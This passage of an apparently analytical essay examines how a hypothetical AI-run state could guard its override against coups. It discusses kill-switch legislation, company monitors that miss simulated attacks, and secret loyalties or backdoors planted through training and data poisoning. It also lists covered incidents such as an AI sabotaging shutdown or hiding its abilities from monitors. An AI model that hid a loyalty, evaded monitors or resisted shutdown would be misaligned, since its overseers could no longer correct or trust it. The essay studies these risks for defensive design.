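Engineers have to build that ability beforehand. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the department restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

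In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot points out that a large organisation runs thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared systems, so stopping everything to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He would rather know exactly which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and be able to revoke them one at a time. This is good advice for a company, but in a state, precise halts are also more useful to plotters. Someone who can stop fuel deliveries to one province, or to the garrisons he distrusts, nearly has the power to redirect. The low threshold should therefore apply only to halting a whole function nationwide.

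The republic has three kinds of fallback. It can restore an earlier version of the steward, which is quick but useless if the older version has the same flaw. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as its training ends and storing copies in several safe places, so that holders can check that the version they are restoring is the one they approved. The republic can also run on fixed schedules, repeating last month's port timetable and fuel allocations while drones stay on the ground. Finally, people can take over, with each police station answering its own calls and hospital managers ordering their own supplies. That requires staff who know how to do the work and practise it every year, and finance ministries tend to cut that kind of expense.

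Whoever runs the fallback governs during a halt. If the president's office ran it, two loyal holders could give the president control of the state by switching the steward off, so the power to stop would also be a power to redirect. It would be better to leave the ports to the port authorities, the hospitals to their boards and the police to regional commanders.

A better fallback also makes a lower threshold for a halt safe. If the republic can run tolerably for a month without the steward, plotters gain little from capturing two holders. If a halt closes the ports within hours and nobody can reopen them, a 2-of-9 rule lets two people extort the country, and the republic should probably raise the threshold to three or four until the fallback improves.

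### Who commands the armed systems

Forethought's most direct proposal for the armed forces is that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. In the army game, the number needed for a coup fell when other units lacked fuel or stood idle, so a state would have to reconsider its limits whenever the condition of its other forces changed.

Forethought suggests two ways to follow the rule. One is to keep the existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons. A general could then command a large number of them only through human subordinates, any of whom could refuse. In the republic, 15 officers, each commanding one drone squadron, would again decide separately whether to join a coup. This would slow the weapons down, and armies want autonomous systems partly because large groups of them can act together without waiting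 for people. It also matters who can dismiss the officers, because a general who could replace all 15 in an afternoon would in effect command the drones himself.

The alternative is to let large groups of weapons act as one but require several people to approve their orders. Larger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvals, and a court would have a chance to veto unlawful orders. This keeps the weapons coordinated and resembles the split design. It also shares that design's problem of common causes, because the high-ranking officers who approve an order may all report to the same chief of staff.

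More speculatively, Forethought considers banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with a domestic insurrection. Forethought warns that the ban could have dangerous edge cases. For example, plotters might deceive the systems into treating loyal troops as foreign invaders. The ban would also stop the drones from defending the government. If the republic's drones could neither join a coup nor resist one, plotters would need 34 units instead of 40, a small loss for a large gain in safety.

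Forethought also wants people to control a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that is "more hard-coded", so that it does not depend on a neural network having learned the right behavior. This supports separating the two powers in the technology as well as in the law. Redirecting a steward has to work through the trained system, because the steward must understand its new goals. Stopping it doesn't require the trained system, so a switch that cuts power to the drones' control links would work even if the steward had come to disagree with the people holding the switch.

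None of these arrangements helps if the drones secretly obey someone outside the chain of command. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about government and politics after human-level AI, is associated with a proposal that rival parties jointly inspect AI-run security forces. A governing party has little reason to look for a hidden loyalty to its own leader, but the opposition has a strong reason to, and each side would also watch the other's inspectors.

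Such an inspection could follow Forethought's recommendations. Auditors would need access to the inside of the model, its training data, and preferably the training code and its full change history. Several independent groups would try to make the system misbehave in a wide range of scenarios. Legislators from all the major parties would see the full document describing how the system is meant to behave. An inspection covers only the version inspected, so each retrained version would need its own inspection, and the 30-day wait in the split design leaves time for it.

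Joint inspection has limits. Forethought says that detecting secret loyalties needs more research, so inspectors from two parties might agree that a system had none because neither could find them. Despite their rivalry, two large parties might both accept a system that treated a growing third party as a threat to public order, which is a reason to include courts and regional governments too.

### Laws that would create a stop power

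Several legislatures are debating whether officials should be able to shut down powerful AI. The proposals mostly concern models that companies run, and nobody wrote them for a governing AI, but they are the closest thing to draft laws for an override.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems after a "covered incident". By default, it would apply to systems that were trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and are offered to others by companies that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

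The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement, so the decision has a one-of-one threshold. All three serve under the president, who therefore effectively holds the power.

The order can require a company to stop running the model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or users, or shut the system down. None of these actions would give the model new goals, so the bill creates a power to stop. Two features blur the line between stopping and redirecting. First, the list is open, since an order "may include" these actions, though any action must be proportionate to the incident. Second, when the Secretary writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, one measure to consider is moving operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. This is a sensible way to keep operations going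 during a halt, and the Secretary must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But restoring an earlier version comes close to redirecting the system if the Secretary can choose the version.

After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend users whom the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the terms of service. Used honestly, this power is less damaging than cutting off everyone, but it would also be more useful to a government that wanted to hamper its opponents during a crisis.

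The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in a federal appeals court, and the bill has no rule on whether the order stays in force during the review. Customers who depend on the system cannot appeal. Congress receives a report, but the report has no deadline. The order has no expiry date, and companies that defy the order risk penalties of up to $20 million a day.

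A stop power should be used first and reviewed later, because delay could be fatal and people can usually reverse a halt. But the bill lacks a second group that can end a halt. In the split design, five holders can restart the steward within hours, even if the two who stopped it object. Under the bill, a company that receives an unjustified order has to rely on the Secretary who issued it or on a court to lift it.

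The definition of a covered incident matters even more for coups. Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These all describe an AI that disobeys. If plotters lawfully operated a system and it carried out their plan to seize power, it would be doing what its operator intended, and the Secretary might have no grounds to act. The bill covers companies that offer their systems to others, so it would also exclude a steward that a state built and ran only for itself.

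The bill may also leave a gap for incidents that begin in testing. Lieu's office presented it as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to the Commerce Department's improvised use of export law against Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

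On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. In October, Brett Guthrie, a Republican, had also spoken in favour of requiring kill switches, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The broader FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would also give one official, the Secretary of Commerce, the power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

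In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A government minister could direct the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the use of an AI had compromised important networks and created a catastrophic risk. The amendment covers harm by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it would apply to someone who used an obedient AI to attack the state, a case the American bill might miss. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises, which the American bill does not require.

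The British version also has problems as a model for an override. A minister who used it to shut down a whole data centre would also take offline any newspaper or opposition party website hosted there. The data centre could not resume work until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. That is prudent for a private service, but it would prolong the paralysis of a state that depended on the system.

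The House of Commons debated Sobel's clause in June along with many other amendments. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version in the House of Lords in early September, describing it as a last resort (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea later that month. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). On 19 October ministers proposed their own amendment to help them learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government very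 broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

The government's objection is weaker for a governing AI, because a state can turn off its own steward. But if the steward depends on a foreign model, another government may be able to turn it off too. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the June debate, in which the chair of the Commons technology committee warned that a foreign state's decisions could derail Britain's digital plans, and cited the American order against foreign users of Fable 5.

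Two other measures are further along. The consultant Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, notes that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask for a general-purpose model to be restricted on or withdrawn from the EU market. In September the governor of Oregon ordered work on safeguards for AI that the state buys, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. Oregon's order is modest, but it is closer to the republic's problem than the other measures because the government would be the user.

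### How companies stop their own systems

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes AI companies' procedures for stopping their models. A strong AI system runs on many computers at once and cannot be stopped by unplugging one of them, so companies combine monitoring with ways to pause agents and cut off their resources.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This default would be useful in an override because the activity stops if nobody can reach a decision. Plotters would gain nothing by making staff hesitate and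 would have to get someone to declare the alarm false.

OpenAI's eventual goal is a shutdown that needs no human decision in severe cases. An automatic switch has no holder whom plotters could bribe or arrest, but they could try to keep its monitor from detecting the coup or trigger the switch falsely. Current monitors also miss many attacks. When Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The republic could reasonably add an automatic halt, but it would still need its two-holder rule.

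Some switches cut off something the AI needs to operate. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents use. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, though it said existing versions of the technology need hardening against people determined to get around them. Such chips would give a state a way to halt the steward that the steward could not easily evade. They would also give the licensing office the power to stop every AI running on them, so a state that adopted them would need to divide that office's authority as carefully as the override itself.

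### Having no override

A state could instead build a steward that nobody can redirect. Plotters would have no override to capture, and neither a president nor a committee could order the steward to surround parliament. This design appeals most to people who expect rulers to be more dangerous than machines.

Someone, or the steward itself, would still have to decide what its rules meant in cases the rules' writers had not foreseen. Forethought examines three approaches for AI systems in general, and each gives a plotter a different target. If the AI follows the writers' intentions, it may act on intentions that nobody else could see in the text, which gives the writers enormous power. If it defers to an appointed committee, the committee could stage a coup. Supreme courts also interpret the law, but an army would be unlikely to support judges who baselessly claimed to run the government,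 whereas a steward trained to defer completely would obey a committee that did the same. If the AI interprets the text for itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody had noticed, with no one able to correct it.

Forethought thinks a more promising approach is to have the AI predict what the committee would decide if its members were sane and acting in good faith, but concedes that this is less well defined. Its firmest recommendation is to use a great deal of effort and computing power to search for strange cases in advance, and to choose rules that fail catastrophically as rarely as possible. Such a search would improve any steward, but it can't cover every case, and a steward without an override has to get the remaining cases right without help.

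In a state without an override, the founding would be the decisive moment. Whoever wrote the steward's rules or trained it before launch could set its loyalties permanently, and no one could correct a hidden clause once the steward was running. An override at least gives later governments a chance to discover and undo what the founders did.

Losing the ability to correct the steward also does more harm as time passes. A steward that suited the republic on its first day would still follow the same goals after a war, a new constitution or a change in what citizens wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plotters have a 0.1% chance each year of capturing a well-divided override, while a steward without one has a 2% chance each year of developing a serious fault. Over 30 years, the risk of capture with the override is about 3%, and the risk of a serious fault without it is about 45%. Having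 no override would be better only if serious faults were rarer than captures, or if a captured steward did far more harm than a faulty one. The second condition is plausible, since a faulty steward might only misallocate fuel while a captured one served a tyrant.

A state that took this possibility seriously could keep stop power and abolish redirect power. The holders could switch the steward off but never change it, and parliament would have to build a successor by ordinary legislation while people and fixed schedules ran the country. Plotters could use the holders to paralyse the state but not to command it. Choosing the successor would still be a form of redirection, though a slow and public one. This arrangement suits a state that can function without its steward for a year or so. The republic could not, so its parliament would face great pressure to accept whatever replacement was ready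 first.

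## Where plotters would turn if the override were well guarded

If the republic adopted the split design and found nine holders whom nobody could bribe, deceive or round up, plotters would try to control the steward without the holders' consent or overpower the state with a different AI. Some of these routes would also give a sitting president control without an obviously illegal act.

### The office that chooses the holders

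A president who fills vacant seats among the nine holders can gain the override lawfully. Suppose one seat falls vacant each year and the president always gives it to a friend. After six years the friends can give the steward new standing orders, which need six holders' consent, and after seven they can retrain it or change the holders. Any two of the original holders can still take a change to the constitutional court, but after eight years only one of them is left. Each appointment is legal, so the first unlawful act may be the order the friends then approve.

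A parliament friendly to the president could shorten the wait by raising the number of seats from nine to fifteen and leaving the thresholds alone. The president could then appoint six new holders, who could redirect the steward at once. Writing the threshold as two-thirds of the seats would make this harder, because the six would then need four of the original nine.

A president can also leave seats empty. With four of the nine vacant, the remaining five can restart a halted steward only if all of them agree. Two captured holders could then halt it and keep it off. If all nine seats were filled, their seven loyal colleagues could restart it. The law should therefore fix the number of seats as well as the thresholds, and let a reserve holder take any seat that stays empty for a month.

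The usual defence is to divide the appointments. If the president, parliament and the courts each choose three holders, none of them alone can supply the six required. But a president whose party controls parliament in effect chooses six, so the opposition should choose some of parliament's three.

Plotters could also target whoever writes the holders' rules. Under the split design, an order that sends police towards parliament counts as redirection and needs six consents. A ministry that could amend that definition by regulation might reclassify the same order as traffic control. Changing the definition should need as many consents as changing who the holders are.

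### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol already had lawful command of South Korea's armed forces when he declared martial law in a televised address on the night of 3 December 2024. He moved against bodies that could restrain him. Daum's *Fate sealed* lists the five grounds for removing him that the Constitutional Court later upheld: the declaration itself, decrees restricting political activity, an attempted military blockade of the National Assembly, orders to track lawmakers and legal professionals, and interference with the independence of the National Election Commission.

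Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began (Associated Press, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The soldiers could have kept the lawmakers out if they had been willing to use their weapons, and the cabinet could have ignored the vote. Yoon could give orders to both, but he needed them to keep obeying after the Assembly had voted against him.

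A steward guarding the doors would have removed some of those chances to refuse. Under the split design, though, an order to seal the parliament would need six consents and a 72-hour wait, while Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours. That protection disappears if a president can suspend the override's rules by declaring an emergency, so the constitution should forbid such a suspension.

Yoon called in 11 cabinet members shortly before he announced martial law, and several testified that he only informed them of his decision. The Seoul High Court found that he had violated the rights of nine others by leaving them out or telling them too late. A president who decides which holders of an override to summon could likewise inform some of a decision already made and leave out the others or tell them too late.

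Other officials helped by giving orders that looked routine. The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, had the official in charge of exit bans report to work and asked the head of the prison service to check how much room the prisons had. In October 2026 an appeals court found that both instructions made him a key participant in an insurrection and sentenced him to nine years (The Korea Times, *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years*, 2026). A steward would already have had the prison figures and would have had no reason to wonder why the minister wanted them that night.

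The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of his own party in favour (CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*). The next contest was over appointments to the Constitutional Court, where three of the nine seats were empty. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, did not appoint the three justices the Assembly had chosen. Removing a president takes six votes, so with six justices on the bench a single dissenter could have returned Yoon to office.

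Han's successor as acting president, Choi Sang-mok, filled two of the seats but withheld the third appointment. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled this unconstitutional but set him no deadline (International IDEA, *Republic of Korea*, 2025). Four justices later said that Han, too, had acted unconstitutionally (JURIST, *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president*, 2025). Eight justices heard the case and unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April. The vacancies could have saved him, though nobody has shown that either acting president intended this.

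A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal verdict. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and Yoon maintains that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he meant it as a warning to the opposition. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly because he had used presidential security forces to resist arrest. So some of the people around him did keep obeying him after his impeachment.

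On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced Yoon's sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. It found that the flights were meant to provoke the North and so create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). The republic's holders can switch on wartime settings without delay, and a president who can provoke a neighbour may get six honest holders to approve one. No setting, even in wartime, should therefore allow the steward to act against parliament, the courts or the election authority.

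Commanders in the army game would also demand better odds before joining a coup, because they would face these prison sentences if it failed. The sentences have no such effect on a steward, which cannot go to prison.

### The training of the AI

A loyal AI worker obeys its leader openly, and other people can at least object to that. An AI with a secret loyalty seems to serve the state while it advances someone else's interests. The override's holders could give valid instructions for years and see the steward carry them out, until its hidden master needed it to disobey.

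Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish secret loyalties from two simpler kinds of tampering. A model may have a consistent political bias, which ordinary testing can find fairly easily. Or it may have a backdoor and behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger. A model with a full secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would work out for itself how to help its master in each new situation. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may soon acquire them.

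The leaders of the company that trains the AI are the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in it. Forethought imagines a chief executive who has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, that generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the military deploys one of the successors. All this could happen without any human employee knowing. In another of Forethought's scenarios, engineers ask for an AI that has ethical limits as well as legal ones, and managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. The resulting AI will help to plant a secret loyalty if no law forbids it.

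Outsiders have less control over the result but more opportunities to tamper. Much of the text used to train an AI comes from the public internet, and Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. Such a backdoor is still much simpler than an AI that understands a coup and aims to help a particular general win it.

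A secret loyalty in the steward could be enough for a coup under the same five conditions as a captured override. It would give plotters the steward's 15 drone squadrons and its control of fuel without their having to get six consents or wait 72 hours. The holders' best remaining protection would be the separate off-switch for the drones, but they would have to realise in time that they needed it.

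The proposed defences work at different stages. While engineers build the steward, the republic can have one team choose the training data, another run the training and a third test the result, and keep records that none of them can alter. Forethought adds that a company's security should hold even against its own senior executives, who in most organisations can ask for an exception. Outside auditors can then inspect the finished model, as rival parties would in a joint inspection.

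The fingerprint that lets holders check a restored version can also show whether anyone has changed the model since the audit. Engineers run a standard calculation on the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and publish the short result. Changing even one weight changes the result. But the fingerprint will still match if the loyalty was there before the audit and the auditors missed it.

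Nobody can yet detect secret loyalties reliably, and Banerjee and Aarne think that certainty may never be possible.

They therefore assume that some compromised models will get through, and also recommend monitoring AI systems in use and blocking harmful actions. They want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison advanced models. The republic could run its own exercise, in which one group plants a harmless loyalty in a test copy of the steward and the auditors try to find it, so that parliament knows how far it can rely on an inspector's approval.

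### The supplier and the machines

A company that supplies the steward might be able to switch it off or change how it behaves. American officials argued this in 2026, in their dispute with Anthropic over its limits on military use of its Claude models. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. The memorandum was the government's main justification for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

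Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model already in use. Once the company hands over a finished model, it has no access to it and cannot see what the department's staff type into it. Any change means replacing the old model entirely with a different one, after the department and the cloud companies have tested it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque, and it argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

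A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case under a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", and that the company's good intentions made no difference (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and the case was still open in November.

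The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Lin's finding concerned a model after delivery, while the appeals judges focused largely on how the company designs it. A supplier therefore has most influence over a steward when it delivers a new version. If the republic runs its own copy, tests each new version and keeps the old one ready, it can refuse a bad delivery. The republic is much more exposed if the steward runs on the supplier's computers, because the company can cut everyone off at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

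Plotters could also target the choice of supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The agency that runs government purchasing suspended its models the same day, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The officials may have wanted only a cooperative contractor, but a president whose steward refused unlawful orders could use the same purchasing powers to replace it with one that obeyed. In the republic, replacing the steward takes seven consents and 30 days, and cancelling its contract should require at least the same.

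Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. In the army game, plotters who control no drone squadrons need 47% of the 85 human-run units, while plotters who control all 15 squadrons need only 29%, or 25 units. If three suppliers provide five squadrons each and plotters capture one supplier, they need 41%, or 35 units, provided that the other squadrons don't take part. Using three suppliers therefore removes most of the plotters' advantage, but the republic has to pay for three systems and get them to work together.

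Whoever runs the data centres can stop the steward by turning off the power. Commanding it is harder, because the steward accepts only instructions signed with the holders' key. An intruder might load a different AI onto the same computers, but drones and police terminals that first checked its fingerprint would reject its commands. Controlling the hardware therefore mostly lets plotters stop the steward, which still gives them considerable power if the ports cannot work without it.

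*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry among democratic countries to reduce the risk of one group or country gaining extreme power. The republic could also use this idea by keeping a second data centre in an allied country, out of reach of a general who seized the capital. The ally could then turn off part of the steward, so no function should depend on the foreign site alone.

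### Exclusive access to stronger AI

Plotters might leave the steward alone and use a better AI against the state. Forethought warns that a few company executives or officials could have sole access to AI systems that surpass the best human experts in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. An executive might claim to need exclusive access for security or to speed up the work. Forethought thinks that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions of copies, each of which might do a month's thinking or more in a day.

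With such a system, plotters could develop weapons without employing anyone who might report them, or hack the robots and drones that the army already has. The override keys would then be of little use to the nine people who hold them. The system could also help plotters with the other targets, for example by looking for gaps in the law on appointments or hiding a loyalty too well for the auditors to find.

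The AI's help would be enough on its own only if the AI were as capable as Forethought supposes and the plotters had time to turn its advice into weapons or working intrusions. An AI somewhat better than everyone else's would make them better planners, but they would still need soldiers. The danger is also greater if one project is far ahead of the rest, because the government could not get help from another company with a similar system.

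A mild version of exclusive access already exists. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior American officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access, according to Lin's order. There are good reasons to delay the release of a model that can break into computers, but every such delay leaves a small group with abilities that nobody else has.

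Forethought proposes sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups without releasing them to everyone. Companies would also report what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and legislatures would hire people who can understand the reports. In the republic, the constitutional court's technical staff and the opposition's defence advisers could have the same access as the president's office. If the strongest AI belongs to a foreign company, which is likely for a country of ten million, the republic would have to negotiate that access before a crisis.

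Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these defences before seizing power, but argues that some, such as limits built into the technology, are beyond any one person's control, and that leaders may never seriously consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. The second point is speculative, but it fits Capozza's view that plotters wait for good odds. Both points are reasons to put the defences in place before anyone knows who will be in office when they are needed.

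The table ranks the targets in a state like the republic, starting with the one that most deserves a designer's attention. The ranking is a judgement that nobody has the data to test. Reach is how much of the state plotters would control if they took the target, and visibility is how likely others are to notice in time to stop them.

| Target | Who could get to it | Reach | Difficulty for plotters | Visibility |
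|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the AI | The developer's leaders and senior engineers, foreign intelligence services | Everything the steward runs | High | Very low |
| Office that chooses the holders or writes their rules | A president, a parliamentary majority | The whole override, after some years | Moderate for a leader with a majority, very high for anyone else | High, though each step looks lawful |
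| Exclusive access to stronger AI | Company executives, a few officials | Possibly the whole state, if the AI is far better than any human expert | Very high today | Low |
| Supplier | The company, and the ministry that hires it | Large when a new version arrives, otherwise a stoppage at most | Moderate | Moderate if the state tests each version |
| Data centres and chips | Their operators, foreign governments | Mostly a stoppage | Moderate | Very high |
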